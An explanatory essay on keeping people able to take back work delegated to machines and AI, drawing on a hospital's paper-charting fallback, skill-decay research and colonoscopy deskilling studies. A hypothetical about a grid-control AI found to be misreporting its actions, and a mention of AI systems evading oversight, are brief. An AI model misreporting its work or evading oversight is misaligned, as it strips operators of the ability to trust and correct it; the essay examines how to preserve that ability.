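# Preserving human competence so that delegation to machines and AI can be reversed

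## What does it mean to keep people able to do work that machines now do?

On 19 February 2026 a ransomware attack hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, and its managers shut down the whole network, including electronic patient records. For nine days staff used paper charts, and News From The States reported that some were doing so for the first time in their careers.

The episode was a reversal of delegation. Delegation means handing a task to a machine or an AI system so that people no longer routinely do it, as hospitals did when they moved charting from binders to databases. Reversal means that people take the task back, for a few hours during an outage or for good. A fallback is whatever does the work when the usual system is unavailable or people no longer trust it. In Mississippi it was paper and the staff who could use it, but it can also be a second machine or a safe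 shutdown. Preserved competence is the ability to do a delegated task, kept up on purpose after the handover. Much of the skill that the hospital drew on in February may not qualify, because it seems to have survived by accident, in people old enough to have trained on paper.

Researchers who design AI agents use the word delegation more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats it as a series of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The framework lists reversibility as a property of tasks, meaning how far a task's effects can be undone. A drafted email, for example, is easier to undo than a deleted database. But people may be unable to take back a task even when its effects are easy to undo. Nurses can correct any single chart entry that software got wrong,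 but if they have never charted on paper, they may still be unable to take over charting.

### Short fallbacks and lasting withdrawals

In a short fallback, people only have to keep going until the machine is restored, and they can postpone some work. The University of Mississippi Medical Center closed its clinics across the state but kept its hospitals and emergency departments open, and it restarted chemotherapy on 23 February, adding patients through the week. Nursing leaders suspended their normal auditing so that everyone could concentrate on patients. Engineers call this degraded mode, which means operating with some systems missing, at lower speed, volume or quality. The centre also relied on unusual effort from its staff and students. *This has pulled us together* (2026), an account by the hospital's own writers, describes physicians helping nurses, medical students escorting patients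 and staff without duties turning up to ask what they could do. News From The States reported that February revenue came in about 20 per cent below budget and that hospital leaders expected it to rebound.

Nine days of working on paper are weak evidence that the same hospital could do so for a year. In a lasting withdrawal, staff cannot just hold out until the system returns. Postponed appointments come due, audits have to resume, and helpers go back to their own jobs. The people who remember the old method retire, and someone has to train their successors from nothing.

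The reasons for returning to manual work also differ. An outage forces people to fall back on it, whereas they choose to withdraw from a system, usually because they have stopped trusting it. The Mississippi case had elements of both. The vice chancellor, Lou Ann Woodward, wrote in the University of Mississippi Medical Center's *#UMMCStrong, Always* (2026) that managers quickly decided to shut down the network to contain the damage, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that every system would stay offline until staff could test it and confirm that it was safe. For nine days, the hospital refused to use systems that it did not trust. The disruption was bearable partly because the hospital had procedures for working without those systems and enough people who could follow them.

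### Why competence needs upkeep

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on this difficulty, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automating a process plant removes the practice operators need when the automation fails. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new output level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a novice when he has to take over. He will not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Something is probably already wrong with the plant if he is taking over, so he needs more skill than usual after losing some of it. Knowledge also suffers from lack of practice, because people readily recall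 what they use often and come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice wherever managers would find that idea laughable. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

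Bainbridge based her argument on a modest number of studies of plants and flight decks, and later researchers have measured how fast skills fade. Still, her worry about later generations of operators fits what happened in Mississippi. Kim Barrier, who directs nursing quality for the adult hospitals there, said that nobody had charted by hand for an extended period in nearly 15 years. Jill Cutrer, who manages a 29-bed ward, relied on experienced nurses to guide colleagues who had never documented care on paper, and a professor of medicine taught students and residents to write out orders. The hospital's account stresses teamwork and gives no figures for errors or patient outcomes, so it is better evidence of which staff knew how to use paper than of how well paper charting worked.

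Organisations that want to keep an old skill alive have five main kinds of practice to choose from:

- Revived training: an organisation teaches a skill again after dropping it, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation.
- Unaided practice in live work: people do some real cases without the automation or the AI, as airline pilots do when they fly by hand.
- Drills: staff switch the system off, or act as though it were off, and run on the fallback for a set time.
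- Reserves of people: some people who no longer do the task every day stay trained, and the organisation can call them up.
- Analog systems kept running: cash, paper ballots and similar systems stay in ordinary use beside their digital replacements.

These overlap in practice. A hospital ward that uses paper charts for a morning as a drill also gives its staff practice working without the computer system, and it will probably find that it needs to restock its forms.

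### What reversal needs besides competence

If no person or other machine can do a task, switching off the system stops the task. In that case, reversing the delegation requires human competence, but many other things can prevent a reversal even when people are competent.

Keeping people able to do the work also means keeping equipment they can operate. The Mississippi nurses knew how to look after patients but at first lacked stationery. Leaders met overnight to order supplies, a project manager turned a room into a document centre, and Cutrer's team took an old mailbox out of a locker to hold vital-sign sheets and laboratory forms. In some areas staff wired computers directly into printers. Bainbridge had anticipated a similar problem in control rooms, where operators who were highly practised with computer-generated displays could lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible, if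 ironic, to show the main process readings on directly wired instruments.

People who take over from a machine also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that and must act on minimal information. Some failures happen too fast for human skill to be the fallback, however well people maintain it. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where a fault can develop within seconds. She concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever that costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

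An organisation also needs enough people who can do the work. Cutrer's hospital said it needed more hands on deck when it moved to paper, because people were copying out every order and dose that software had previously recorded. Having enough people gets harder as machines do more of the work. An organisation that has cut its staff to match a machine's productivity may keep a few excellent practitioners and still be unable to cover the essential work.

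Someone must also have the authority to switch back to manual work, and want to. Delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues define it, transfers authority along with the task, so an organisation has to settle in advance who may take that authority back. Different people may have the skill, the authority and the willingness. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers, who wanted the automation left on, had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

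With AI, reluctance to work without the technology may more often come from its users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, observes that people may hand work to AI because it is convenient and practical. Making them do tasks without it could therefore reduce the benefits of AI and run against their own incentives. The review also mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether employees have come to depend too heavily on AI systems. Such a drill can reveal dependence, but someone must still be willing to give up some of AI's benefits to reduce it.

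### Why the question arises for AI

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system decide minute by minute which power stations run, and after two years its engineers find signs that the system has been misreporting what it does. If the control-room staff can still run the grid, the company can switch the system off and accept some lost efficiency until it understands the problem. If they cannot, the company has to choose between a system it distrusts and a blackout, and it will be tempted to leave the system running. Even with a working off switch, any safety plan whose final step is to turn the AI off depends on someone or something else being able to do its job.

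Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways people might lose control of AI. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, broad adoption makes people so reliant on AI, for decisions or other important functions of society, that their control erodes without any system working against them. Keeping people competent matters in both cases. It makes shutting down a misbehaving system less disruptive, and in the passive case the loss of competence is itself part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues also report that some researchers argue weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors.

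*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose influence gradually and passively. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence gives people influence even when they are not exercising it on purpose. A government needs its citizens' taxes, and it needs officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, can give their citizens less attention. If AI does most of the work, the paper argues, both sources of influence weaken together. The losses also spread from one system to another, because economic power buys political influence and states shape culture.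 The process ends with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently, and it requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor a plot by any machine.

Two steps in this argument directly concern skill. Kulveit and colleagues call the first anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely and more necessary. On this view, competence can start to decline before any work is delegated. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer no measurements of it. The second step is competition. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, and countries face similar pressure, so an organisation that pays to keep its people in practice may be at a disadvantage.

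Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI autonomy in particular domains and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. They expect measures that hold back AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because every such measure gives up some value, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. In their account, people have influence because the economy and the state need them day to day. Keeping a reserve of trained people who aren't needed day to day would not restore that influence. It would only keep open the option of doing without the AI, though a government that wanted to restrict AI in some sector would find the restriction hard to enforce if no people could do the work.

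Researchers disagree about how far the risk extends. Bengio and colleagues allow that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold, but they call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that methods for detecting effects on that scale are lacking. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two of the gradual scenarios, that of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI-induced harms wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse. It says such accounts commonly assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The electricity company's predicament doesn't depend on that assumption, because it involves one firm and one system. The civilisational version does require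 evidence that local losses add up. Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their proposals, and one indicator they suggest is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make.

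## Which human skills matter for taking delegated work back?

A hospital that wants its radiologists to be able to work without AI has to maintain five abilities, and one person may have some without the others. One is doing the task, which means reading a scan without software markings and writing a report that a surgeon can act on. Another is judging the machine's output, which means telling whether its findings are right and whether it missed anything.

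In the first hours after the AI stops, someone has to manage the switch-over. They must find out which scans the system had already read, put the rest in order of urgency, call in extra readers and warn the emergency department about delays. Teaching trainees to read scans alone matters mainly if the withdrawal lasts. Someone also has to decide what the work is for and when to stop the machine. In breast screening, that includes deciding how many healthy women the programme should call back to find one more cancer, and how many odd results it should accept before it withdraws the software.

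### How the abilities come apart

Checking work can be much easier than doing it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors takes longer. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) separates easy, bounded checks like this one from checks that require nearly as much competence as the work itself, such as deciding whether a mathematical model rests on sensible assumptions. Radiology involves both kinds. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, a junior doctor may see at once that it is a fracture, though she would have missed it alone. When the AI marks nothing, she can check only by searching the whole image, which is the original task.

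People who do a task well can also be poor judges of a machine that does it. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the very experienced readers classified 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Long practice evidently did not protect them from bad advice. The size of the harm is less clear, because these figures don't show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion.

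Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access may have gained so little because they worded their questions badly or rejected good answers. Either would mean that their medical knowledge did not make up for a weakness in working with the model. This is only one trial, though, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

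People's ability to judge a machine's work is not always the weak point. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected a mistaken first reading more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. Choosing that threshold means deciding what the screening is for.

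Researchers can test the skill of judging on its own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a protocol for measuring how well people evaluate new claims after they lose access to the AI they have been using. One group sees the AI's verdict first, another must record a judgement before seeing it, and a third practises on similar claims without AI. Comparing the groups would show how relying on a machine to check claims affects people's ability to check them alone. The protocol distinguishes this ability from the quality of decisions people make with AI, which can be high even as their own ability falls.

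There is less evidence about the other abilities. The closest evidence on the switch-over comes from aviation, where automation seems to erode pilots' hand skills less than the thinking needed to diagnose a failure (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). On teaching, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had radiology residents reread mammograms with AI. When a resident's classification stayed the same and only her confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Teachers therefore have to find out where a trainee's confidence comes from. Similarly, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance and recommends following them up.

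People can also lose the skill of deciding when to use the machine. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that some gave tasks to generative AI without thinking much about which ones to delegate. It treats that choice as a professional skill in itself, which can fade along with the skill of assessing applicants.

### Is judgement enough?

If people can stay good at judging and deciding without doing the work themselves, an organisation might preserve those skills and let technical skill go. The philosopher Shannon Vallor comes near to this view in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which holds that moral skills, such as knowing when force would be excessive, matter far more in themselves than craft skills. People regret the loss of handicraft even when machines make equally good objects. Losing moral skill would be much worse, she argues, even if machines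 made better decisions about whom to attack, because a soldier's moral character helps to separate military force from criminal violence and makes a real peace possible afterwards. This is a reason to keep moral skill for its own sake, even if nobody ever has to take work back from machines.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that users who cannot trace how a system gets from input to output can still learn how it tends to behave, much as a handler learns to read an animal, and so judge when to rely on it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, so a commander who can cope with the present threats should keep deciding for herself, but may hand over a limited job, such as firing interceptors at incoming missiles, if she expects a second front to overwhelm her. They suggest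 that attention to virtue and judgement might turn the loss of technical skills into "re-skilling" in humanistic ones. They offer this as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards and do not claim that technical skills can be abandoned.

The usual reply is that good judgement requires practice, and Vallor herself argues this. She imagines a program that defends government networks and asks a human supervisor to approve each counterattack. The supervisor is fit to overrule the program only after making the same or similar decisions many times and learning from correction. She asks where the supervisor would have learned this if people no longer make such decisions. Supervising teaches little when the supervisor has a fraction of a second to object, or dozens of drones to watch. Vallor also doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight to replace real decisions.

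Others make the same point about civilian work. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), junior staff who leave the drafting to AI eventually lose the knowledge they need to notice its mistakes. Osano describes a pessimistic reading in which a student who never learned the correct form of a derivation cannot spot the error in it.

Osano argues that generative AI differs from the pocket calculator, which did not ruin mathematical understanding. Students learned the basics before they relied on calculators. Calculators could also do only a narrow part of the work, so students still had to learn to build models and write proofs. Generative AI produces plausible work at every level, and novices often cannot tell when it is wrong. Osano leaves open whether people must always do a kind of work before they can judge it, or whether that is only how universities have taught mathematics.

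The reply is strongest where checking means redoing the work, as with a scan the AI has marked clear, and weaker where there is an easy way to check. On moral skill, both sides argue mostly from theory. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews, and it cites one classroom study with a modest effect.

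Wood and Rebera respond to the worry about lost skills by arguing that people should delegate only when their judgement would otherwise run out. That requires people to know how much they can handle, but Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that people struggle to assess the limits of their own expertise. The proposal also depends heavily on individual character. Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion, argues that human capacities need surroundings that offer practice and challenge, and that some AI environments take these away. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy when a system always takes over the same narrow task first.

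Their rule also makes it harder to take work back. They hold that anyone who has delegated a task should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise she didn't need to delegate. If the machine fails that evening, she has to take over when she is least fit to do so.

Taking work back requires both kinds of skill, whatever the moral worth of each. Doctors who can tell that an AI has become unreliable but cannot read scans themselves are unable to take over, like the electricity company whose staff can no longer run the grid. If doctors read scans well but defer to the AI, they will probably never stop it.

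### Choosing what to preserve

No organisation can maintain every skill it has delegated. Which ones it should keep depends on how soon harm begins if nobody does the task, how long people would take to relearn it, whether another supplier could step in, and what minimum service is tolerable. An organisation needs to maintain a skill if harm would begin before people could relearn the task and no other supplier could step in. The minimum service determines how many people need to keep the skill. The estimates below are rough, and an operator would want to replace them with its own figures.

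| | Restarting a power grid | Reading urgent scans | Writing marketing copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Within hours, as batteries and backup generators run down | Within minutes or hours, for a suspected stroke or internal bleeding | After weeks, mostly as lost sales |
| Relearning | Months, with almost no chance to practise on the live grid | Weeks or months for a lapsed radiologist, years for a newcomer | Days or weeks for a competent writer |
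| Another supplier | A neighbouring grid, if it still has power | Readers elsewhere, unless they depend on the same AI | Freelancers, agencies or another AI model |
| Tolerable minimum | Power for hospitals, water and communications, then everyone else in stages | Every urgent scan, while routine ones wait | Last year's copy, or none |

Restarting a power grid and reading urgent scans require different kinds of skill upkeep. After a total blackout, engineers begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then connect lines and customers gradually to keep supply and demand balanced. A mistake can black out the grid again. The job needs a small crew that performs to a very high standard, and much of the skill they must maintain is managing a switch-over. Restarts are rare even where people run everything, so ordinary work would not keep the crew in practice anyway. Urgent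 scans arrive day and night, so a hospital needs many people who can read them adequately.

A firm that lets its copywriting skills lapse can hire a writer or reprint an old brochure, but it still needs someone who can judge whether an advertisement's claims are true and decide what to tell customers. These may be the only skills worth preserving for this task.

The answer on relearning changes with time. People who rely on a tool to do a task can lose the ability to do it themselves, which is called deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, says that restoring the practice the AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy. That works for people who once had the skill. People who used the tool from the start may never have acquired it, which is called never-skilling, and they would have to learn it from scratch with a teacher. A radiology department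 could therefore score "months" on relearning while its older readers are there and "years" after they retire, even with the same scans and software, so it would have to ask the four questions again every few years.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a different test, which is to avoid losing the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These include making informed decisions over a lifetime, taking part in democratic decisions, and moral thinking, which the abstract claims AI cannot simulate. It objects to relying on a language model to write one's first academic essay, but not to using a pocket calculator. This test protects people's independence, while the four questions protect a service that others rely on. A school may therefore have good reason to teach writing even if no company needs to keep its copywriters in practice.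 Restarting a grid matters a great deal to the public but would not obviously count as a fundamental skill, although one of the abstract's arguments concerns an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area.

### How many people are enough?

Once an organisation has chosen a task, it can estimate whether its people could carry the essential part of it. The fallback capacity ratio, F, divides the essential work that people could do unaided by the essential work that must be done:

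F = (n × q × s) / V

Here n is the number of people available, q is the number of cases each could handle in a day at full skill, s is the share of that skill they have kept, and V is the essential daily load. Suppose a hospital network receives 2,000 urgent scans a day and has 60 readers, who could each read 50 scans a day at full skill and have kept 80 per cent of that skill. Then F = (60 × 50 × 0.8) / 2,000 = 1.2, so the network has a fifth more capacity than it needs. F falls to 1 if ten readers are absent or if s drops to about 0.67, and below 1 some urgent scans go unread.

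That margin is easily lost, because it depends on having 60 readers on duty each day. If 60 is the number on the payroll and each works five days in seven, about 43 are on duty and F drops to 0.86. If all 60 are on duty but six spend the day supervising trainees, F is 1.08. Staff cuts could lower F further. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by about 44 per cent while detecting more cancers. Screening is not urgent work, but if the network cut its 60 readers in the same proportion, it would have 34 left and F would be 0.68.

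Readers can also have enough capacity over a whole day and still fall short during busy hours. If 800 of the 2,000 urgent scans arrive between four in the afternoon and ten at night, and the readers' shifts are spread evenly over 24 hours, they can handle only 600 scans in those six hours. F is then 0.75 for the evening, although it is 1.2 for the whole day. Urgent scans cannot wait until morning, so the evening figure is the one that matters.

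The essential load depends on how long the fallback has to last. If another 1,000 routine scans arrive each day and the readers have spare capacity for 400, the backlog grows by 600 a day. A hospital can tolerate that for a week, but over a year the routine scans become essential too, so V rises to 3,000 and F falls to 0.8. V may also grow because AI makes scans cheap to read and doctors order more of them.

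The hardest number to find is s. A value of 0.8 could mean that a reader reaches her old accuracy but takes a quarter longer on each scan. If she keeps her old speed but misses more cancers, the ratio overstates what she can do, so a hospital should set the accuracy it requires before it counts scans. *AI's real danger is what it does well*, a commentary in Social Europe, proposes that institutions regularly test what their people can do without the system and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance. It calls this a dependency index and says almost no institution records one.

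Such a test would measure the readers' unaided performance, which is half of s. The gap differs from s because it widens whenever the AI improves, even if the readers have lost no skill. To calculate s, a hospital also needs to know how well the same readers worked before they had the AI, and it can measure that only before it delegates the task. Readers who trained with AI from the start have no such record, so the hospital would have to compare them with colleagues who learned without it.

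## How fast do unused skills fade?

The share of skill that people keep after handing over a task, *s* in the fallback capacity ratio, depends partly on how long they go without doing it. Psychologists call the loss skill decay. The standard estimate comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), a meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues that pooled 189 results from 53 articles. It measured loss as an effect size, d, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between people). Immediately after training the loss was practically nil (d = −0.01), but after more than a year without practice it averaged 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would by then do worse than about 92% of the group did originally.

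That average covers very different tasks. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and skills for tasks that reward speed lasted better than those for tasks that reward accuracy. Researchers also distinguish closed tasks, which follow fixed steps to a definite end, from open tasks such as steering, which require continuous adjustment. Military trainers have long found that people forget procedures quickly, because they must recall every step and one step may not prompt the next, while continuous skills such as riding a bicycle can last for years. This matters for reversal because taking over from a machine often begins with a rarely used procedure. The pooled results suggest that operators' recall and diagnosis may fail sooner than the physical timing that Bainbridge worried about. Simulator studies of airline pilots suggest the same.

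The figure of 1.4 would be a poor guess for the skill loss of a radiologist who has used AI for a year. Most of the pooled studies taught people a new task and then had them stop altogether. She still looks at scans every day, and she has practised for far longer than she needed to get the task right, which psychologists call overlearning and which slows decay. The averages also do not trace the decline of any one skill, because the short and long intervals came from different studies of different tasks. Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in a larger meta-analysis of procedural skills, again found that rates of loss vary widely.

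Researchers have measured resuscitation skills more closely than most others, because a training manikin can record the depth and rate of every chest compression. Yang and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of health workers trained in advanced life support and concluded that their abilities decay within six months to a year, with practical skills fading before knowledge. In a randomised trial, Anderson and colleagues (2019) had hospital staff practise on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 per cent of the monthly group gave excellent compressions, against 26 per cent of the three-monthly group, 21 per cent of the six-monthly group and 15 per cent of the yearly group. The monthly group had only 26 people by then, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the others, so its more motivated members may have been the ones who stayed. Even so, a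 resuscitation certificate commonly lasts two years, and many holders probably fall below the standard long before it expires.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Deskilling is harder to measure than disuse because people who rely on a tool keep working and lose practice in only part of the task. The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer bowel cancers later. The AI systems in the study mark possible growths on the screen.

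*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly three months before the installation with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 cases under the new arrangement. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

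Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

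The doctors did not find fewer dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas per examination stayed level (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and cancers went from six to eight. Among patients who had any adenomas, the average number found was also unchanged. The doctors therefore seem to have become worse at finding smaller or less advanced growths, although serious ones were too rare in this sample to rule out a decline in detecting those too.

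### What else could explain the drop?

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same weeks. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and they probably saw a different mix of patients. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and included more men, which raises it. The reason for referral was not recorded in 37 per cent of cases.

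Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors who hurry find less, whether or not they have used AI. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to examinations without AI. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

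In examinations done with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 per cent), a lower rate than before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same device reported a relative gain of about 20 per cent, so the rate with AI should have been near 34 per cent if neither doctors nor patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the doctors had become worse and that the software made up only part of the loss. They add that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group had already been using it. Zhou thought this hard to support without checking who performed the unaided examinations in each trial. A simpler explanation for the low rate with AI is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

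Chance may also account for some of the fall. The centre that started highest, at 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 points, while the two that started near 22 per cent fell less. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 male doctors from 25.2 to 22.4. By these counts, the five women accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections but did roughly a quarter of the examinations. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean), and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the best centres. The figures would look much the same if AI did the most harm to the most skilled doctors.

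Some of the subgroup figures also need correcting. The article as printed in October 2025 gives a confidence interval of −18.9 to −2.4 for the three surgeons, which would make their decline statistically significant. But the article's own counts (27 of 124 before, 10 of 74 after) give an upper limit of +2.4, so the decline could be due to chance. The interval for the centre with the highest starting rate has the opposite misprint, and that centre's decline is significant. Neither error affects the main result.

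### Lost skill or lost attention

Simple disuse is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (about 47 per cent) without AI, and only three months had passed. Specialists with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma that quickly.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking them. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, wrote to the journal that endoscopists seem to wait for the algorithm's cues instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. They were most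 concerned about trainees, who might never develop the search habits of good endoscopists.

If the cause is attention, the loss could be shorter-lived than ordinary skill decay. A doctor who knows the AI is gone for good may go back to searching as she used to within days or weeks, whereas one who loses it for a single morning may not. The study did not follow the doctors through a lasting withdrawal of the AI, so it cannot show whether they would have recovered.

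In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as skill reallocation, a change in what doctors practise. A doctor who can count on software to spot growths may spend more effort exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only where institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading, and they want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. The Polish data can't be used to test for reallocation, because the study did not record how well doctors exposed the bowel or judged what they found.

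In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez, whose review searched the medical literature up to August 2026, also treats the finding as a signal from a single study open to confounding. It is the only one of the review's nine main studies to examine unaided skill after AI use.

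### A three-year study that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then paired patients who had AI with similar patients who did not, using a score that combines their recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. They divided the doctors into two groups, split at a detection rate of 25 per cent before the AI was installed. They tracked each group over time with cumulative summation, a running total of how far each result departs from a target, in which a lasting change in performance appears as a change in slope.

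*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 endoscopists, grouped by whether they started above or below a cutoff. Over three years, neither group got worse when working without AI. The higher group improved, and the lower group showed no significant change.

| | Polish study | Japanese study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 4 centres, 19 doctors | 1 centre, 53 doctors |
| Period | About 3 months on each side of the AI's arrival | 3 years |
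| How AI use was divided | By day | By room |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 after matching |
| What the researchers compared | Detection rate without AI before and after | Trend in detection without AI over time |
| Finding | Fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent | Rise among stronger detectors, no change among weaker ones |

The two results can both be right. A dip in the first months, when doctors are still adjusting to the software, might not show up in a three-year trend. Different patients, training or supervision could also explain the gap, and AI may not have caused the Polish decline. Three years is a much better test of slow decay than three months, and the Japanese study has more doctors. But it has no group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors who were better at detection might have improved as much or more through experience alone.

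*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomed the finding as robust evidence against deskilling, but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly attributed the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, when every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026), a letter about the Japanese study, accepts that the results make deskilling less of a worry, at least in Japan, but points out that doctors found serious lesions more often in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggest that the AI's markers distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East*, from Okumura's group, reports invasive cancers at 1.8 per cent without AI and 0.7 per cent with it, and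 high-grade adenomas at 4.6 and 3.0 per cent. The group replies that the counts were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference. They attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients.

The counts in the reply support part of this answer. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, or 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients, with 2,356 patients in each group. The published percentages make sense only as shares of all the lesions found, and that total is larger with AI because the software finds many small ones. Counted per patient, the gap in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but the gap in cancers, 31 against 16, remains and is hard to attribute to chance. The dispute suggests that a hospital could keep its detection rate steady while its doctors became worse at finding the lesions that kill people.

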